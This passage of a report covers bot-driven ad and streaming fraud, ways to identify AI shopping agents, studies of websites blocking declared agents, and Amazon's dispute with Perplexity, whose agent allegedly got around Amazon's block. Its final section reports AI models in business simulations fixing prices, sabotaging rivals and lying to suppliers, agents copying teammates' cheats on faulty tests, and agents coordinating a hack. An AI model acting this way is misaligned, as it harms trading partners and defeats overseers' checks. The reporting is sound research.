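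The first scheme, Methbot, ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Its operators rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centres and used them to load ads on imitations of pages from more than 5,000 real sites. The Drum's *Russian ‘ad fraud king’ convicted of $7m ‘Methbot’ scam* (2021) reports that the imitated sites included The New York Times. The software simulated people scrolling through pages and pausing videos. The operators leased more than 650,000 IP addresses and registered them falsely to make the servers look like home computers.

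The second scheme, 3ve, used real home computers. Between December 2015 and October 2018, its operators allegedly had access to more than 1.7 million computers infected with malware. Hidden browsers loaded ads on fake pages without the owners noticing. The operators also checked whether security companies had flagged a machine as a source of fraud.

| | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|
| Source of false visitors | 1,900+ rented servers | 1.7 million+ infected computers |
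| How they seemed to be households | 650,000+ falsely registered addresses | They were in real homes and businesses |
| Cost to advertisers | More than $7 million | More than $29 million |
| Average per address or computer | About $11 | About $17 |

As the last row shows, Methbot earned about $11 per fake household address over its 27 months, or about 40 cents a month. A check that cost it that much per address would have wiped out its income. But 3ve did not have to pay for most of what made its fake visitors convincing, because it hijacked other people's computers and internet connections.

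MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* still gives a much larger figure for Methbot, $3 million to $5 million of ads sold a day. White Ops, a company that sells bot detection, published that range in December 2016. At $3 million a day, Methbot would have taken in the $7 million from the court case in less than three days. The court figure is safer because the White Ops estimate may count the price of ads that the operators offered or displayed, and much of that money never reached them.

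Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia each arrested one of the eight defendants at the request of the United States, and the other five were still free when prosecutors announced the charges. Aleksandr Zhukov, who led Methbot and called himself the "king of fraud", went on trial in Brooklyn, where a jury convicted him on all four counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. In November 2021 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, according to the department's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*. The forfeiture was about half of what the scheme cost advertisers.

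### A public list of authorised sellers

Methbot could sell ad space on a fake New York Times page because buyers had no quick way to check who was allowed to sell the newspaper's ad space. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, introduced a fix called ads.txt, a public text file in which a website lists the companies that may sell its ad space. The buyer's software checks the file and rejects offers from sellers that aren't listed.

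The list works without detecting bots, because a fraudster who imitates a newspaper's page still cannot edit a file on the newspaper's own website. Unlike most defences in these cases, it costs very little and does not inconvenience readers.

In the best-known test of ads.txt, in 2018, the Guardian's American arm worked with Google and an advertising agency to buy its own ad space. When the buyers ignored ads.txt, 72% of their spending on video ads went to sellers the Guardian had not authorised, but almost none did when they bought only from listed sellers. The test covered one newspaper, and Google has an interest in making online advertising look safe, but the result is what one would expect from how the list works.

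There is also quite good evidence that the authorities stopped 3ve. The FBI took control of 31 web domains used in 3ve and a related operation, and searched 89 servers. Google and White Ops, which had helped the investigators, reported that 3ve's requests for ads fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Advertisers may still have lost as much money to fraud overall, because other operators could take 3ve's place.

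Fraudsters soon found ways around ads.txt. In 2020 Integral Ad Science, another company that sells fraud detection, described a network of bots it called 404bot, which invented page addresses on real websites. The company said 404bot exploited sites whose ads.txt files had grown so long that nobody was checking the sellers listed, and estimated that it had cost advertisers at least $15 million. A fraudster can also set up a genuine website, accurately list itself as the seller in the ads.txt file, and send bots to visit.

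### A musician with a thousand bot listeners

Streaming services pay musicians according to how often people play their songs, so fake plays can earn money just as fake clicks can. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times.

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes a calculation that Smith emailed to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. Together they could produce 661,440 streams a day, worth $3,307.20 at half a cent each. Playing 636 songs in 24 hours allows about two minutes and 16 seconds per song, so the accounts must have played day and night.

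Prosecutors alleged that Smith had as many as 10,000 accounts at times. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the sign-up details. He paid for the subscriptions, usually through family plans, which cost less per person. From about 2020 to 2023, he moved $1.3 million of the proceeds onto debit cards, many under invented names, largely to pay for the subscriptions.

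Smith's main difficulty was getting enough songs. Streaming services looked for songs with suspiciously many plays, so he had to spread the streams over a huge number of songs. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", he wrote in December 2018. He had already tried using another person's catalogue and selling false streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough.

An AI music company solved the problem by agreeing in February 2019 to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming income, whichever was greater. If Smith's 661,440 daily streams were spread across 200,000 songs, each would get only three or four plays a day. The bots were still ordinary scripts, but the AI-generated songs made their activity much harder to detect.

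Companies noticed signs of fraud, but their early warnings did not end the scheme because Smith could dispute them and continue through other companies. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and that October it said it would remove all his releases. A streaming service reported fraud in March 2019. Smith denied everything each time, and by June 2019 he was claiming $110,000 a month. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some songwriters' royalties in the United States, did not stop paying him until 2023. A shared record of suspected accounts might have stopped him sooner, although it could also shut out an honest musician after one mistaken report.

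In March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The indictment had alleged that he made more than $10 million. The original charges carried up to 60 years in prison (Fortune, 2024), but the charge he admitted carried a maximum of five. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

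*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. An industry group told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk. The forfeiture alone would not change that, because a fraudster who could lose only the stolen money would still expect to gain if there were any chance of escaping detection. The prison sentence is therefore the more important deterrent. But Smith is the first person convicted of streaming fraud in the United States, so others may still think they are unlikely to be caught.

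### How a shared pool spreads the loss

Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had not really affected other artists, but prosecutors disagreed because fake streams reduce the royalty paid for each real one. Suppose a streaming service sets aside $1 million of its monthly revenue for royalties and listeners play 200 million songs, so each stream earns half a cent. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake streams, the service divides the same $1 million among 210 million streams, and each earns about 0.476 cents.

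| Recipient | Streams | Without fraud | With fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artist | 10,000 | $50.00 | $47.62 |
| Popular artist | 1,000,000 | $5,000.00 | $4,761.90 |
| All other artists | 198,990,000 | $994,950.00 | $947,571.43 |
| Fraudster | 10,000,000 | $0 | $47,619.05 |

The small artist loses $2.38 and would probably never notice. Smith's lawyers could be right that he did little harm to any one musician, but the losses add up to everything he took. Musicians also can't be relied on to protect their own income, since none of them loses enough to make an investigation worthwhile.

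The service pays the same amount in either case and keeps the bot accounts' subscription fees, so, like Ticketmaster with resale fees, it may have less reason than its suppliers to stop the abuse. But record companies are large enough to notice a loss of nearly 5%, and they can put pressure on a service that ignores the abuse.

The pool also let Smith pay for subscriptions and still profit. By his own figures, each account brought in about $95 a month, several times the price of an ordinary subscription. A service could instead divide each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber played. A bot account that paid $10 a month could then never earn its owner more than $10, however many songs it played. This would remove the profit without the service having to tell bots from people. It would not stop somebody who used stolen accounts, and it would also move money from honest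 artists whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen only occasionally.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, which makes it less useful to spread fake streams thinly across many songs. At Smith's 2017 rate, however, his bots produced about 241 million streams a year, enough for 241,000 songs to reach the threshold. The rule also costs musicians with very small audiences all of their recording royalties from Spotify.

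### Deezer's figures on AI music

Smith needed a special supplier to get songs in quantities that anyone can now generate. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) reported that in November 2025 it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music delivered to it. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, or more than half of new music on peak days.

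AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures applied to the same period, fraudulent streams of AI music would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams. Deezer excludes the manipulated streams it detects from royalty calculations, so other artists lose money only to the ones it misses.

Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so few people come across them by chance. This reduces genuine plays but not fraudulent ones, so the 85% figure is higher than it would be on a service that recommended AI music. "Up to" also suggests that the usual share was lower. Deezer has a commercial interest in the problem, because it has been selling its detection technology to other companies since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026).

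AI music is also distinct from streaming fraud. Some people choose to listen to AI songs, and Smith's scheme began with music made by people. A service that banned AI tracks would punish some honest uploaders and leave fraudsters free to use human recordings. Deezer's policy seems better designed, because it labels AI music and withholds payment only for manipulated streams.

### Ad clicks by AI agents

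An AI agent that shops for its owner may also click on ads. Wilbur and Zhu define click fraud as any click that does not come from a potential customer. An agent looking for a plumber is acting for a potential customer, so its clicks would seem legitimate under this definition. But Google's definition of invalid clicks at the time included clicks by "robots" and "automated clicking tools", which could cover the same agent.

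The two definitions lead to different bills. Suppose an agent opens ten plumbers' ads at $5 each to compare prices, where a person would have opened three. If the search engine counts the clicks as valid, the plumbers pay $50 instead of $15, and still only one of them gets the job. If it counts them as invalid, it charges nothing, even though it found that plumber a customer. Charging per booked job would avoid the need to decide which clicks are valid, but the search engine would have to rely on plumbers to report their bookings honestly.

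The bodies that set standards for counting ads already have rules for bots that identify themselves. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement in the United States, requires companies to filter out known bots and most traffic from data centres. Measurement companies apply this rule to AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI developers. Excluding crawlers' ad views is easy to justify because crawlers don't buy anything. DoubleVerify, which sells ad measurement, reported in 2025 that AI crawlers produced about 16% of the invalid ad views it traced to known bots in 2024.

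The same rules fit shopping agents poorly. Clicks from an agent that runs in a data centre may count as invalid even when the agent is about to buy something, while clicks from an agent in its owner's browser can look like the owner's. Advertisers would then pay for the second agent's clicks but not the first's, although both agents did the same job.

The company that sold an ad normally refunds the advertiser for an invalid click. Wilbur and Zhu describe this as search engines' standard practice when advertisers present evidence that a false click got through. The advertiser therefore has to find the evidence, which is difficult if the agent does not identify itself. A large retailer can pay a measurement company to look for it, but a plumber who has lost $5 probably will not.

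If advertisers knew what share of clicks came from agents that were only comparing prices, they could lower their bids to compensate, as in Wilbur and Zhu's model. As long as that share is uncertain and changing, they are more likely to cut their budgets, and a smaller budget is easier for a competitor to drain.

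## Telling permitted shopping agents from hostile bots

Shops have the same difficulty with AI agents as advertisers do. For two decades, shops could treat software at the checkout as a warning sign, because honest customers placed their orders themselves. Now a customer may use an agent to buy a birthday present, and a test that separates people from machines would turn that customer away. The same test would let through the buyers Elite Events hired, because they were people.

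Agents can also tie up stock even when nobody intends it. Suppose ten shops sell the same toy, and 100 customers an hour each send an agent that puts the toy in a cart at all ten. The agent buys from the cheapest shop and abandons the other nine carts. If sales are spread evenly, each shop gets ten sales and 90 abandoned carts an hour. With 15-minute holds, the abandoned carts keep an average of 22.5 toys off sale at each shop. A shop with only 20 left would often show "sold out", as it might during a deliberate denial-of-inventory attack.

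An honest agent may have a good reason to fill a cart, because some shops reveal the full price only at checkout. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to assess the public pages of 330 online stores. They could work out the total cost, including tax and delivery to a New York address, at only 18. At 178 stores, the pages did not give enough information to work out the total, usually because of tax. At the rest, the rules gave no clear result or the program could not read the pages. The true number may be higher than 18, because an AI model that checked 192 of the verdicts on prices and terms agreed with only 62%, and most of the errors made stores look worse than they were.

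A shop that shows tax and delivery charges on the product page gives agents less reason to fill carts. It could also reserve items only when payment begins, although a slow human buyer might then lose the item.

Good counts of shopping agents' visits are scarce. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells bot protection, reported that AI crawlers made up 20% of its verified-bot traffic in 2025, according to *Beyond Bot Labels* (Kim, Seo and Jeong, 2026). De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite network data in which page requests triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. That growth may have started from a very low level, and it includes requests made when someone asks a chatbot to read a news article. Neither figure covers 2026 or counts purchases. Such counts may also miss agents that work inside their owners' browsers.

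### How an agent can prove who sent it

A program normally identifies itself to a website with a short text label, such as "ChatGPT-User", which anyone can copy. Some AI companies therefore publish the IP addresses their agents use, so that a website can check whether the label and the address match. This is little help to a small developer with no IP addresses of its own.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, identifies an agent by a signature instead of an address. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Each signature expires, so a copied one soon stops working.

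Other schemes cover the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records, called mandates, of what the customer authorised. It also requires the shop to sign the checkout it offers. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, the card networks have added ways to identify agents and their own records of what the customer authorised.

Suppose a customer wants a particular board game for at most $50, including tax and delivery. If the shop, the agent and the card network all use these schemes, the purchase could go like this:

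1. The customer approves the instruction, and the payment software signs it as an Intent Mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy and the price limit.
2. The agent requests the product page with a signed request. The shop, or the company that filters its traffic, checks the signature.
3. The agent compares the price and terms with the customer's instruction.
4. The shop prepares a checkout for one game at $46 in total and signs it, which commits the shop to those terms.
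5. The customer approves the checkout, which creates a signed Cart Mandate. If the customer is away, the agent can go ahead within the limits of the Intent Mandate.
6. The card network recognises the agent, the customer's bank approves the payment, and the shop sends a receipt.
7. If the customer later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the mandates, the signed checkout and the receipt.

### What a signature leaves open

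The signed request proves which company's agent visited the shop, and the mandate proves that the customer authorized the agent to spend. But de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that these records do not show that the cart matched what the customer wanted. If the agent chose the German edition of the game for a customer who reads only English, every signature would still be valid. The shop's signature proves only that the shop promised certain terms, and the shop may break that promise.

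A valid signature also doesn't show an agent's purpose. A broker can authorise an agent to buy concert tickets just as a fan can. If a broker sends 1,000 agents from 1,000 accounts with the same well-known AI company, the signatures show the ticket site that all 1,000 requests came from that company, as they would if 1,000 fans had each sent one agent.

The AI company could give each of its customers a number that stays the same at a given shop, and the shop could apply its purchase limit to that number. The limit would be only as strong as the AI company's checks on who opens an account, and a broker could still get around it by opening accounts with several AI companies.

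Payment mandates have another weakness against denial of inventory. If the shop reserves the game when it prepares the checkout, an attacker can hold it without paying. The shop could instead reserve items only after an agent presents a mandate backed by a payment card. That would make the attack more expensive, but Key Investment Group allegedly had thousands of card numbers.

### How websites treat agents that declare themselves

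Agents have little reason to identify themselves if websites respond by turning them away. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often this happens. In October 2026, the researchers sent requests to 4,705 popular websites under 16 identities. In the main test, the requests to each site came from the same network and software, and nearly all differed only in the identity label. The researchers also loaded each page several times as the Chrome browser to see how much it changed when the identity stayed the same. The table gives some of the results.

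| Label | Sites that refused it but served Chrome |
|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

A program that claimed to be an AI agent therefore fared much worse than one with an unfamiliar name. Many of these refusals were reasonable, however, because the researchers were impersonating bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Googlebot, and their requests did not come from those companies' addresses.

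To see how a genuine agent would do, the researchers used Anthropic's own page-fetching tool to request 180 pages that had refused their copy of Claude-User. The tool retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14%, for example because of the site's published rules. The sites blocked only 2%. If the 77% held for all the sites that refused the copy, the real tool would be unable to read about 4% of sites, down from 17.7%.

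A developer without a recognised address is worse off. In the main test, about 61% of the refusals a program received under AI labels disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome. A small company that labels its agent honestly therefore loses access it could get by lying, and if it lies, websites lose information they could have used to manage agents.

An earlier study, *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026), found that sites penalise disclosure even when the program claims no particular identity. In February and March 2026, the researchers opened the front pages of 10,000 popular sites in four browser set-ups. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, was blocked on 15% of sites when it ran without a visible window and on 7% when it ran with one. Firefox was blocked on about 7% in either mode.

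Windowless Chromium labels itself as windowless by default. The researchers removed the label and returned to the sites that had refused only this version. Of the 784 that responded, 75% let the browser in. Its behaviour had not changed, so most of the extra blocking was a response to the label. The rates for a shopping agent could be quite different, because these research browsers ran in a data centre and only opened front pages. Almost half of the sites that loaded successfully also ran scripts that look for traces of automation. Many of those sites did not block the browsers, but they could become stricter without installing anything new.

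Shops seem to refuse programs that identify themselves more often than most other businesses. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to open the home pages of 555 businesses with two programs that named themselves and their operator. Neither program could read the page at 19% of the businesses overall, 29% of the retailers and 43% of the 35 travel sites. The travel rate is uncertain because the group is small, though airlines and hotels have good reason to worry about bots that hold seats and rooms.

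The researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, a company whose commercial partner runs a shopping agent, so they have an interest in showing that shops are hard for agents to use. They made no comparison visits with an ordinary browser during this test, so some sites may have refused any visitor from the same address, however it identified itself.

A shop may refuse agents without knowing it. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and filter web traffic, handled traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt file, which lists the pages programs should avoid, did not exclude those agents. A shop that wants agents' business should check its filtering company's settings as well as its own rules.

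### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over shopping agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon objected in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on 19 August. It alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

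Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a temporary order barring Comet's assistant from Amazon. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney saw strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time to build tools that block Comet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the order before it took effect.

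Perplexity argued that its users, not Perplexity, were visiting Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert had conceded that no requests went directly from Perplexity's servers to Amazon. Users log in themselves and must authorise each purchase separately. But FindLaw reports that the assistant sends Perplexity's servers screenshots of what the browser shows, so the servers are still closely involved.

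The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and cancelled Chesney's order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, Perplexity probably has not broken the hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

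Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and is based only on the evidence so far. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service.

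Amazon used that power on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, and telling Muse users that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity is liable on other grounds.

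### The shop's choice and the customer's choice

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon also says Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and shows them products without regard to their shopping history. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

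The security complaint deserves weight, because a flaw in a popular agent could expose thousands of accounts at once, and Amazon would have to deal with the fraud. The comparison with delivery apps is less convincing. A delivery app lists a restaurant's menu and sells its food to the public, while Comet's assistant acts for one customer in that customer's account, more like a friend who helps with the shopping.

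Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity argued that Amazon was more worried about customers seeing fewer ads than about security. Amazon disputed this and said the assistant would make shopping on its site worse, according to FindLaw. Both concerns may be genuine. An agent that ignores sponsored products could save its owner money and cost Amazon advertising income, even if it buys as much as the owner would have.

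The digital-rights group EFF argued that users operate the assistant, so Perplexity does not itself access Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. But a customer's wish to use an agent does not settle how many carts the agent may fill, or whether it may hide that it is an agent.

In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out problems with both positions. If websites can forbid agents in their terms, people could unknowingly break a contract during ordinary shopping, but if websites can't, they may struggle to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software apparently helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might have required Ticketmaster to pursue the brokers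 instead, at least for claims under the hacking law.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but an agent that complies is easy to block. Perplexity would have more reason to label its assistant if Amazon promised to block agents only for harmful conduct, such as storing passwords insecurely or holding stock they do not buy. Amazon is unlikely to promise this while even well-behaved agents reduce its advertising income.

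### Judging visitors by the harm they cause

A shop could also decide which visitors to restrict based on the damage they cause rather than how they are labelled. Kim and colleagues tried this with 12.7 million requests made to a Polish online shop between November 2019 and May 2020. They simulated a cache, a limited store of recently used pages that load quickly. When a new page enters a full cache, an old one drops out. If a shopper later requested the dropped page, the researchers blamed the visitor whose request had pushed it out.

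The worst 1% of visits caused 48.8% of the harm, and visits without a bot label accounted for about half of that. The researchers then simulated keeping selected visits out of the cache, which slows their page loads but doesn't block them. When they selected 3,551 visits by predicted harm, the share of shoppers' requests that the cache could serve rose by 1.04 percentage points. About 0.3 points of that rise came from counting a different set of shoppers. Selecting visits by bot label raised the share by 1.12 points but kept 166,622 visits out of the cache.

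Harm was also concentrated in a few visits at a second online shop, where most of the worst 1% of visits had no bot label. But the data predate AI shopping agents, and the harm measured was slower pages, not missing stock. The method also scores visits only after they end, and a shop under attack has to act before then.

The idea may suit held stock better than caches, because a shop can directly record who holds each item and for how long. In the toy example from the start of the report, 100 accounts each held three toys for 48 hours, or 144 toy-hours per account. An honest agent that abandons one toy after 15 minutes uses a quarter of a toy-hour. If the shop let each account hold stock for only one toy-hour without buying, holding all 300 toys for the weekend would take 14,400 accounts. At 50 cents each, the accounts would cost $7,200 instead of $50, far more than the $1,800 the rival shop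 stood to gain.

The shop would not need to know whether a person, a bot or an AI agent had filled the cart. But like any limit per account, the rule fails if accounts cost almost nothing. It also would not reduce the harm from the 100 customers whose agents each abandon nine carts, since every agent stays well within the limit at every shop. Shops can reduce that harm only by changing when they reserve stock or how early they show the full price.

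### The cost of mistakes

A shop may lose one sale by refusing a permitted agent, but a weekend's sales by admitting a hostile one. In the toy example, the shop would have sold 240 toys at a profit of $20 each, and the attack cost it $3,600 in lost sales. The table shows how likely an attack must be before it pays the shop to refuse all agents for the weekend, assuming that the attacker can use only agents and that customers whose agents are refused all buy elsewhere.

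| Share of sales made through agents | Profit lost by refusing all agents | Chance of attack at which refusal breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $240 | 7% |
| 20% | $960 | 27% |
| 60% | $2,880 | 80% |

Refusing all agents therefore loses a shop few sales while few customers use them, but the loss grows as more do. The table also overstates the benefit of refusal because it assumes that refusal stops the attack. An attacker can leave off the label and pose as an ordinary browser, and a shop that refuses agents by name then turns away honest customers without stopping the attacker.

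Customers may not realise that a shop has refused their agent. Chen and colleagues gave six AI models 38 refusal pages in place of the real ones and asked for a summary and an answer about what the site offered. The refusals materially changed the answers 83 to 100 percentage points more often than normal page changes did. A customer might therefore be told that a shop does not sell something it has in stock.

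A shop can reduce the harm from misjudging an agent by restricting particular actions instead of refusing the whole visit. It could let an unidentified agent read prices and buy, but reserve stock for it only once payment begins. If the agent is honest, its owner can still buy the toy, with a slightly higher risk that somebody else gets it first.

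## How AI agents behave in test markets

A shop that admits AI agents has to guess how they will behave unsupervised. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulated markets, where agents run businesses or shop for imaginary customers. Some tests check whether agents cause harm without being told to, while others measure how easily a dishonest seller can mislead a customer's agent.

### Vending machines run for profit

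The company Andon Labs tests how AI models run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices. Some of the suppliers are hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In Andon Labs' "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location.

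Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an Arena test from July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another and a simulated head office, which never intervened. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. This one-cent cut took all of Opus's water sales overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked head office to fine or disqualify Opus.

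The price cut would have benefited real customers, but the agreement before it was price-fixing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

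Other Claude models had done similar things. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in February that raised the price of water to $3, and it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. It also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Sending competitors to expensive suppliers is the clearest case of economic sabotage in these tests, because it raised their costs.

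Misconduct fell in one newer model and rose in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported in May that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and had dropped the other tactics. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

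Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs per model and four Arena games in September. None of the three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most in the solo runs, with an average final balance of $14,428. The two models that earned less were also deceptive, so this result does not show that deception raised earnings.

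These results come from a few runs of an unusual game in which the models had one goal, their suppliers could cheat, and nobody punished misconduct. A model may also realise that it is in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. The model came only 12th, partly because it placed orders too small for wholesale prices. A model that thinks its suppliers are imaginary may treat them worse than real ones, or it may behave better because it expects someone to read the results.

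In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to customers, so the agents had fewer chances to misbehave than in the simulations.

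### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent working in a team can also pick up bad conduct from the other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session of a model, and about 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to use any trick to pass the test and to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

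Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the record showed one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

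Models differed a great deal. Seeing a cheat accepted raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

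This is only indirect evidence about sabotage. The agents were trying to finish an assigned job, and their cheating harmed no outside business. A model willing to fake a test result might still refuse to block customers from buying a shop's stock.

A shopping service could create conditions similar to those in Vaid's experiments. If its agents shared a log of their orders and one of them got 20 tickets to a concert with a limit of four, the log would show a confirmed order, much as Vaid's record showed an accepted cheat. Other agents might then copy the method even if they had been instructed to respect purchase limits. This is a guess, since nobody in Vaid's experiments bought anything.

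There is evidence that agents can work together to harm an outside company. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, that was a break-in rather than a misuse of features that work as designed.

### Customers' agents as targets

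An agent that shops for someone else can be the victim. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers they received. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

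Agents strongly favoured whichever business answered first, choosing the first offer 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was looking for contractors. A business could therefore win customers by replying quickly instead of offering better value. This could start a race for speed like the one between console scalpers.

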